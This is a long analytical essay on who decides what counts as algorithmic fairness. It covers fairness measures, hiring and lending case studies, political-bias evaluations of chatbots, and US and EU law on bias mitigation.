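The case for calibration is weaker than its survival as a fairness criterion suggests. Hedden argues that using a score that meant different things for two groups would amount to treating people differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Calibration also depends on which groups one checks. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women are all given a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and 60, 40, 40 and 60 of them repay, respectively. The score is calibrated by race and by sex, but it overstates the chances of Black women and white men.

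Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, and everyone in one room had a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while everyone in the other had one with a 30% chance. Calibrated scores would then have to take the room into account. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to drop the requirement that predictions ignore group membership.

Choosing calibration is also convenient for developers. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) shows that in many settings ordinary training produces calibrated scores without any fairness method. It also proves that scores violate equalized odds and demographic parity more strongly as they approach the best possible ones. A developer who thinks calibration is enough can therefore often leave the model alone, which gives developers an interest in believing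 that calibration is the right measure, whether or not it is.

### One threshold for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel favour estimating each person's risk accurately, then applying the same threshold to everyone. As Hedden explains their view, fairness depends on the marginal cases, so evidence that is just enough for a system to flag a Black person as a likely offender should also be just enough for it to flag a white person. Error rates also reflect people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the marginal cases are the same.

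This rule has an obvious appeal. To bring its true positive rates close together, the lender would have to approve group B's middle band and refuse group A's, although people in both bands are equally likely to repay. A refused applicant from group A could reasonably ask why they were treated differently from an equally reliable applicant in group B.

But a lender can satisfy the rule in a way that is plainly unfair. Suppose it ignored everything about group B's applicants except their group, and scored all 200 at 30%. That score is calibrated, because 30% of them do repay. A 65% threshold for all applicants would then exclude the whole group, including the 40 people in its high band. Defenders of the rule can answer that these estimates are not accurate enough, since the lender had better information and didn't use it. They are right, but someone then has to decide how much information a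 lender must collect and who pays for it, and the rule doesn't settle either question.

A common threshold also treats people who pose the same risk as if they had the same amount at stake. If people in group A can borrow from relatives after being refused a loan and people in group B have to go to a loan shark, a refusal harms people in group B more. Hedden would not change a fair prediction, but accepts that different thresholds for different groups may sometimes be the best response to unfairness elsewhere.

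### Judging the whole practice

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues for a move from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. Formal fairness compares numbers at a single decision point. Substantive fairness judges the whole practice, including what the institution does with a prediction, by its effect on social hierarchy. A county worried about unequal risk scores might ask why it jails so many people before trial, and whether it could release most of them and help them get to court. The fairness measures would still conflict, but the conflict would matter less because fewer people would be jailed based on a score.

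This approach is difficult to apply because people disagree about which hierarchies are unjust, the effects of one scoring system on them are hard to predict, and a software company can't reform bail. Green's supporters can fairly reply that the narrower measures also rest on disputed assumptions, and that some wider effects, such as changes in borrowers' credit scores, can be measured. Even so, the approach is more useful to a county deciding whether to use risk scores than to a bank that has to answer applications this week.

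Hedden reaches a partly similar conclusion from the opposite direction. He argues that a fair prediction can have unjust results because of the society around it, and that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. He compares this to a congestion charge, which falls hardest on poorer drivers. A government can keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax, which may work better than complicated exemptions. Hedden admits that such remedies are often politically impossible or beyond the developer's power. In some of those cases, he thinks there is good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

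Reuben Binns's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) applies older philosophical arguments about equality to machine learning. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages that people did not choose, which is close to the college's reason for discounting unequal schooling. Relational egalitarians want people to live as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others, and Green's concern with hierarchy fits this view. A third tradition prioritizes whoever is worst off, which supports the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose.

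These theories also address why differences between groups should concern anyone and which groups should count. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* raises both questions, and using the measures assumes they have been answered. If a lender approved left-handed people less often, no formula for the gap could settle whether it was objectionable. A luck egalitarian might object that nobody chooses to be left-handed, while a relational egalitarian might be less troubled because left-handed people are not a subordinate group.

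### The case for and against developers

Developers have a reasonable claim to decide what counts as fair. They know what data exist, what mistakes the model makes and which corrections have failed. They can't avoid choosing, since a model trained without any fairness method still satisfies some measures of fairness and violates others. They can also act faster than a legislature would, as Google did when it withdrew Gemini's pictures of people three weeks after launch. And a developer that may have to pay for discrimination has a reason to be careful. These reasons are probably enough to leave the decision to developers for products that people can easily do without, such as a music app that balances male and female singers.

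Decisions about loans, jobs and bail are different because the people affected often can't leave or object. A defendant can't pick another risk score, and a job applicant may never learn that they were scored. The developer is unelected and also has money at stake. Hardt and colleagues estimate that some fairness measures reduce a lender's profit far more than others, so a lender that chooses between them is also deciding how much profit to give up.

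A development team is also unlikely to reflect the full range of public opinion. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) doubt that researchers alone are the best people to define fairness. They asked 43 people for judgements about pairs of defendants in the COMPAS data and found that ideas of fairness varied widely even in this small group.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. Developers may have to choose a definition of fairness first, but others could still overrule them. Liability is a weak safeguard if it falls on the deployer rather than the developer, or if outsiders can't detect the discrimination. On the other side, a more representative team would notice more problems, but nobody would have authorised that team either. Public bodies also have interests of their own. A county, for example, may want to spend less on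 jails. The real objection is to an interested party making a serious choice for people who can't escape it, when no one can correct the result. That objection applies to some governments as well as to companies.

### Wong's procedure for choosing

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that choosing a fairness measure is primarily a political task. According to Wong, the measures conflict, and pursuing any of them may sacrifice something else of value, such as public safety if a court releases more defendants who are dangerous. Every choice therefore favours some people's interests. For example, judges want high-risk labels to be right, while defendants want to avoid being wrongly labelled. A better algorithm can't settle that kind of conflict. Many philosophers hold that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent is wrong unless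 something justifies it, and that in a democracy, people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

Because reasonable people will continue to disagree, Wong looks for a procedure whose results they could accept even when they lose. The model is one that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care, where no budget can meet every reasonable claim. It sets four conditions:

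- Publicity: whoever decides publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- Regulation: a public authority makes sure that organisations, including private companies, meet the other conditions.

Wong adds that a company's choice is legitimate only if the company explains in ordinary language whom its system will affect and how. He gives Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, some credit for publishing its measure and its reasons. But the company published them in response to ProPublica's criticism, which suggests that such disclosure depends heavily on outsiders who can check the results.

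The relevance condition is the hardest to apply, because "fair-minded" is vague. Wong discusses a stricter version by Gabriele Badano, in which decision-makers seek reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Overall efficiency therefore can't simply outweigh the claims of the most vulnerable.

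If the lender keeps its policy, it will refuse some people in group B who would repay. Equalising selection rates would mean either more defaults in group B or fewer loans for reliable borrowers in group A. Under Badano's condition, the lender couldn't defend its choice just by pointing to profit. But the condition doesn't establish whether someone wrongly refused has a stronger complaint than someone left with a bad debt, and Wong acknowledges that it provides no standard for deciding between such claims.

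Wong doesn't think a vote would be enough. In an earlier project, researchers let an online crowd vote on which inputs a fair system could use, then designed the system accordingly. Voting adds up preferences, but nobody has to give reasons or listen to the people who stand to lose.

All this takes time, and a hospital that discovers bias in its software shouldn't wait for a public debate before correcting it. Under the revision condition, the hospital can make a provisional choice and change it later. Open procedures also favour people with time, money and organisation, which is harder to fix. At Upstart, a company and two advocacy groups, not ordinary borrowers, appointed the monitor. Wong recognises that a demand for reasoned argument can exclude people who express themselves differently, and suggests making room for personal stories and rhetoric. That may help participants to be heard,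 but it doesn't help people to become participants.

The most serious objection is that public debate may legitimize a majority's prejudice. A rule requiring good reasons should exclude prejudice, but somebody has to apply that rule, and prejudiced people rarely describe their reasons as prejudice. Wong assumes that the competing views are morally and politically justifiable, which sets this problem aside. A procedure like Wong's therefore needs limits that consultation cannot override, such as a legal ban on discrimination.

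### Knowledge, authority and responsibility

Much of the argument about whether developers may decide what is fair treats three questions as one: who knows enough to choose, who has the right to choose, and who is responsible for the result. Medicine usually separates them. A surgeon knows the risks of an operation, the patient decides whether to have it, and the surgeon is responsible for any carelessness. A fairness measure affects thousands of people at once, so individual consent can't serve the same purpose, but the three questions are still distinct.

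The lender's developer knows the error rates, while borrowers know what a refusal or a default does to a household. Both kinds of knowledge should inform the choice, but neither gives anyone the right to make it for everybody else. More information doesn't necessarily give people more power. Two common ways to explain an algorithmic decision are to disclose how the system works and to tell people what would have changed the result. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both can leave people dependent in troubling ways, even though they are meant to empower them. An applicant who learns that £2,000 more in savings would have secured a loan still has no say in whether savings should count.

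Responsibility also needs separate arrangements. Johnson's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* criticises the usual focus on opaque algorithms as too narrow and treats accountability as a social practice. Publishing a threshold makes nobody accountable unless someone can demand an explanation and act on a bad one. Accountability is harder to arrange when one organisation develops a model and another deploys it. New York's public hospitals chose the thresholds for their asthma model themselves, so they can reasonably answer for them. If a vendor had built the choice into the scores without saying so, the hospitals would have had to defend a decision they didn't know anyone had made.

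### Following the law

Developers could avoid much of this by obeying the law and leaving moral questions to legislators, who have the authority that developers lack. Courts can then hold companies to the laws that legislators pass. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), an article in the *Florida State University Law Review*, resists calls for new rules on algorithms and argues that discrimination law already provides most of what is needed.

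This is hard to dispute as a minimum, but the law often doesn't specify how to measure a disparity. Many developers use the four-fifths rule to check that they comply with the law, although *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it can flag harmless practices and miss suspect ones. Even an instruction to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate policies can be ambiguous. If the lender approves the middle band as well as the high band in both groups, its accuracy stays at 79%. The gap in selection rates grows from 40 points to 45, but the impact ratio improves from 0.33 to 0.44, so which policy counts as less discriminatory depends on the measure used.

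Wong also argues that the law may fall short because algorithms can disadvantage people by patterns that match no protected attribute, and because legislation changes slowly. Legal duties can also conflict. A lower threshold for one racial group may reduce disparate impact but count as disparate treatment. Many developers respond by avoiding any use of race, though Hellman thinks US constitutional law doesn't require that much caution. A system might, for example, use race only to decide which other facts to rely on. Unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Hellman argues that using race this way could make predictions more accurate and fairer.

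A developer that only wants to follow the law therefore still has to choose how to interpret it, usually on the advice of its own lawyers. Their job is to protect the company, and the interpretation with the least legal risk may not be the fairest. If the company published its interpretation and its reasons, as Wong's publicity condition requires, regulators and the people affected could at least challenge them.

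## How developers and their customers choose in practice

Many organisations never formally decide what counts as fair. Whoever is building the model settles it as a technical detail. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues found this pattern in interviews with 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security (*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, 2024).

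A typical case is the balance between false positives and false negatives. Judging how bad each mistake would be takes knowledge of welfare work, but developers often set the balance without anyone who had it. One developer said the municipality had helped define the possible metrics, but two members of the development team made the final choice. A manager relied on the technical staff to say when a model was good enough, and called this "a bit of a grey area". Another manager sometimes couldn't follow the bias analysis, despite having a technical background.

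The developers had not sought this power. One complained that they could not get a clear answer about how the municipality would use the results, and added that the team did not monitor how municipalities used them. On a project to detect misuse of benefits, an adviser was unsure whether the inspectors understood why the system had flagged particular cases.

Interviewees hardly mentioned citizens. One recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model, and attributed this to a general dislike of technology. That may have been true there, but it is easy to assume that people who reject a model have misunderstood it. Amsterdam's Participation Council also wanted its city's model stopped, and it objected to specific inputs.

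Dankloff and colleagues conducted eleven interviews, which can show how such decisions happen but not how often. They spoke only to developers, managers and advisers, so their information about front-line staff and citizens is second-hand.

There is even less evidence from private companies. Mishra and Khazanchi (2023), in *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective*, held focus groups with nine developers at three large US firms in insurance, railways and logistics. The developers mostly saw fairness as following a good process, from data collection to testing. They also included meeting business requirements, which makes the firm's interests part of their definition of fairness.

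### The standard pymetrics set itself

The hiring-software firm pymetrics did choose explicitly. It promised that every model it deployed would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer picks at least 50 current employees as examples of good staff, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. Choosing those employees is the employer's main influence on the model. A pymetrics data scientist then searches for the combination of game results that predicts best with the least bias, much as Upstart's monitor searched for alternative models. The group used to test for bias usually contains more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex. If no model passes, pymetrics may ask the employer to reconsider its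 choice of employees, or it deploys nothing.

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) checked this process at the company's invitation. The auditors, from Northeastern University, read the code for seven completed models and had the full data for one. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the data on current employees, and failed. A careless data scientist could still have released an untested model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made that unlikely.

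Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its staff were co-authors of the paper. The auditors took some sensible precautions. The university received all the money before pymetrics saw the findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish negative results. The scope was a more serious limitation. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of racial and gender categories, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not examine the company's annual checks on models already in use. Their conclusions also do not cover customised versions, although one of the seven models came from an employer that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The audit is good evidence that, before releasing a standard model, pymetrics did what it said it did.

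### Pooled figures and single positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This agreed with the company's own published analysis, which had also pooled the results.

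An invented example shows how pooling can hide a problem. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

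The vendor passes comfortably on the pooled figures, even though a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to a job where the model recommended them much less often than white applicants. Pooling can also create a gap that neither job has, if the model recommends both groups at the same rate within each job but most Black applicants apply for the more selective one.

Bommasani and colleagues separately tested each of the 772 positions that had enough data and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of them. That share was 17.6% before the researchers corrected for false alarms from running so many tests. The 10.62% of positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants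 at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

The result therefore depended on the unit of measurement. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job because regulators wrote them with a single employer in mind. The company chose to publish a pooled figure, and official guidance on New York City's audit law seems to encourage vendors to do the same.

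It is harder to explain how models that had passed a test before release could fail it afterwards. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from the past players in the test group. A company that picks the most predictive model with a ratio above 0.8 may also end up with a model whose ratio is only just above 0.8, so a small change could push it below. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the models were developed, so neither explanation is certain.

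About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect their totals to be too low as a result, since positions with too few answers dropped out of the analysis. The percentages could be off in either direction if people who state their race differ from people who don't. The data also don't show how well anyone would have done the job, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The findings would justify an investigation but don't prove that anyone broke the law.

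A summary by the researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes too far in claiming that such tools increase racial bias. The study did not compare the models with what the same employers would have decided without them. (The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected. That is the share of applications; the share of applicants was 30.7%.)

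Sharing a vendor also meant that applicants faced much the same judgement at different firms, even if each employer thought it was making its own choice about whom to interview. No single employer could have seen this in its own records. Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% every time, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to be almost certain of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

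### A job agency that couldn't see the matching

Unlike the employers that used pymetrics, Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, did not know which fairness rule the software behind its job-matching service applied. Its analysts turn each employer's vacancy into filters and search terms, enter them in a commercial platform called TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist from the profiles it returns. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022.

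The agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs in the middle salary band, and there was no such gap for part-time jobs. The overall figures still looked fine, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

Nobody could say where these gaps arose. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditors how it matched and ranked candidates, or whether it had ever tested the results for fairness. There was also no record of the candidates that a search had left out. The agency therefore had no basis for choosing between matching rules, and could not find out whether the existing rule treated women worse. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people might not have registered, searches might have excluded them, or somebody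 might have removed their records.

The agency's lack of records added to the problems caused by the vendor's secrecy. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so, which search terms they used or why they rejected anyone. It could have recorded this without the vendor's help. The audit data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might account for some of the gaps. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies demand documentation and test results before they buy such a system. A customer has much less leverage once its staff depend on the product.

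### Political bias in chatbots

Companies that make chatbots face a similar choice when they try to avoid political bias. They have to define fair treatment of opposing views before they can measure it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) lists five faults. A model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several legitimate views exist, or refuse to answer without a good reason. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had its GPT-5 thinking model score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias.

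OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defined the aim as even-handedness. The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of Democratic health policies and another for an essay in favour of Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. On separate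 measures, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often (46%) and Llama 4 refused most often (9%).

The ranking is an imperfect comparison because the Claude models had a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still came first, so the prompt can't have been decisive.

Using one's own model as the judge is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers as a check. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But graders that follow the same instructions can agree and still miss what users would object to. The two models also differed on a point of principle, since GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in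 Claude*.

Anthropic still reports on the political even-handedness of its newer models. It has also tested how they handle requests about elections, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The test checks whether a model helps with legitimate requests and declines harmful ones, so a model could pass it and still favour one party.

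### The judgement inside each definition

Each of these neutral-sounding definitions relies on a decision that people with different politics would make differently. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, so somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The company wrote the reference answers that guided its grader, basing them on its published rules for how its models should behave.

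Anthropic's method requires someone to decide which requests are true opposites. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which proposes a similar test, pairs Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. A conservative might think Reagan deserves more praise than Obama, and a liberal the reverse, but the test treats any difference as a fault. Anthropic's method may also penalize a model for reporting lopsided evidence accurately. If nine good studies support a policy and one opposes it, an accurate answer will offer stronger evidence for one side. Benchmarks that gave a perfect score to models that never distinguished between groups had the same problem.

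Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead propose an independent test based on people's approval. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, they define the most neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. Suppose 70% of one side and 68% of the other approve of one answer, 80% and 50% approve of a second, and 40% of each side approve of a third. The third is perfectly balanced, but it is ruled out because both sides approve of the first more. The first counts as more neutral than the second because the gap between the two sides is smaller.

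The researchers put 200 questions on 20 divisive US issues, mostly adapted from Reddit posts, to five companies' models and collected 1,600 answers. They then asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on some of the issues and what they thought of the answers, without revealing which model had written them. On average, people on the liberal side liked the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick more than people on the conservative side did. This was not true of Grok 4.1, but its answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. An average would hide those differences, just as pooled hiring figures do.

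Answers did better when the researchers had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them nearly as much as answers that argued for their own side. The liberal lean of the default answers is therefore unlikely to be only an effect of conservatives distrusting AI, since that distrust would also have lowered their approval of the balanced answers.

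In an earlier study, Harrison (2025) similarly reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics.

These findings don't contradict Anthropic's high scores. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when asked a plain question. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being opaque and for leaving out human judges. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which released its questions and grading instructions. The second is fair, but relying on approval also involves a judgement.

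| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Objective answers by the company's own rules | Equally helpful answers to opposing requests | High and nearly equal approval from both sides |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Members of the US public |
| What somebody has to decide | Which viewpoints are legitimate | Which requests are opposites | Which groups count as the sides, and that they count equally |

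Equal approval is a reasonable aim for questions about values, the only kind the researchers tested. On a question of fact, it could reward an answer for being vague about something one side doesn't want to hear.

Customers have some say in what counts as fair. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standard of even-handedness, and can configure the model to reflect their own views within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

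Politicians also have influence. Anthropic published its test four months after a presidential order on ideological bias in AI bought by federal agencies, and Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024, so the pressure did not create that aim. But a company facing such accusations has good reason to prefer a definition of even-handedness by which it scores well. Both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own tests and used their own models as the main judges.

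## How governments require, restrict or redefine bias mitigation

OpenAI and Anthropic could write their own definitions of political bias because almost no laws specified what to measure. Developers of hiring, lending and welfare systems have less freedom. Discrimination law prohibits some corrections. A few laws prescribe a measurement, others require work at particular stages of development, and since 2025 the US federal government has opposed some of the aims of bias mitigation. Several of these rules changed in 2026, and some of the most discussed have not taken effect.

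### Limits on the method

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more, which is unlawful in employment unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer loses if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Congress wrote this test into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. Using race to close a gap between groups can therefore reduce the risk of a disparate impact claim but create the risk of a disparate treatment claim.

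Setting different thresholds for different groups carries the greatest legal risk. The 1991 law also banned adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end "race-norming", in which public employment offices reported applicants' test scores relative to others of the same race. A hiring model's score probably counts as a test, and if so, post-processing by race or sex is illegal in US hiring even when it works well. Lenders face a similar obstacle, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on these grounds in any part of a credit transaction.

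The law is less clear on whether a developer may use race during training. The leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven. The city threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case if it had kept the results. But the majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

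Supporters of fairness constraints rely on that passage. They argue that the developer uses race only while designing the model, that the finished model applies one rule to everyone, and that the correction doesn't take away a result anyone has already earned. Opponents reply that training a model to change the racial make-up of the people it selects serves a racial purpose, even if race isn't one of the model's inputs. They also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, which ended race-conscious college admissions and rejected racial balancing as a goal. Supporters answer that Harvard considered individual applicants' race, which such a model doesn't do.

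The Court has not settled this question for trained models, but it ruled unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that people from a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A white or male applicant who was rejected because of a bias correction can therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

A cautious company that ranked the methods by legal risk in the US, safest first, would nearly reverse their order of performance in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Group thresholds performed best but carry the most legal risk. Training with a fairness constraint carries less risk, and searching among models trained without race carries less still.

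Some laws restrict inputs instead. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers that use AI in hiring from using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes. The ban does not cover other proxies.

### A compulsory measurement

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for identifying hiring practices that deserved a closer look. Developers could use it as a target, as pymetrics did, but no law required them to calculate whether their tools met it.

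New York City made the calculation itself compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

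The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 275 men and 225 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 61 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.64.

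The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. The audit doesn't have to measure errors, so it need not show whether the software rejected good candidates from one group more often than those from another. An employer that contributed its own data or has never used the tool may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' data. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling can conceal gaps between groups in particular jobs.

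Many employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's final rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. That is narrower than the definition CIO Dive reports, which starts with "any computational process" derived from machine learning or statistical modelling. Under the final rule, an employer whose recruiters give the tool's score and an interview equal weight isn't covered.

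Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the checks on employers. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

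The department also received only two complaints in two years, which is poor evidence that employers obey the law. Candidates may not know that software scored them unless the employer tells them, and an employer that ignores the law probably won't.

Supporters of the law can say that it gives applicants figures they would otherwise not see, without writing one disputed threshold into law. Critics answer that publishing a bad ratio exposes an employer to lawsuits, while publishing nothing has so far carried little risk. The enforcement record supports the critics, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day and the city has promised to improve enforcement. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

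### Duties at named stages

The European Union's AI Act regulates how developers work more than the results they achieve. Its main duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 10 requires a provider, the Act's term for a developer, to examine its training and test data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender's refusals determine who appears in next year's records.

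Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. Under such a rule, the maker of the hospital software would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent medical need, and someone might then have tested that assumption. But the Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or how small a gap must be.

Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age do not get this protection. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that exception in July 2026 and postponed the Act's main duties.

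| | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Article 10 duties for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of Article 10 duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Who may use sensitive data to correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI |
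| Legal test for using it | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |

The European Commission proposed relaxing that test to simple necessity, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the stricter wording. An organisation must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the records, keep them from other parties, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

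These safeguards make some kinds of mitigation harder. A provider that has deleted its data on ethnicity can't use it to check whether the bias has returned. Applying different thresholds to different groups requires knowing each person's group at every decision, which is difficult to reconcile with deletion. The ban on access by other parties may also keep out independent auditors. But a list of people's religion or ethnicity can do serious harm if someone leaks or misuses it, and that harm rarely falls on the organisation that holds the list.

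The permission to use sensitive data already applies, but the duty to look for bias begins much later. The Omnibus creates no such duty for AI that isn't high-risk. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The European Union gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its official journal. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Providers may comply in another way but would have to show that it was adequate, so many will probably treat the standard as the definition of acceptable bias.

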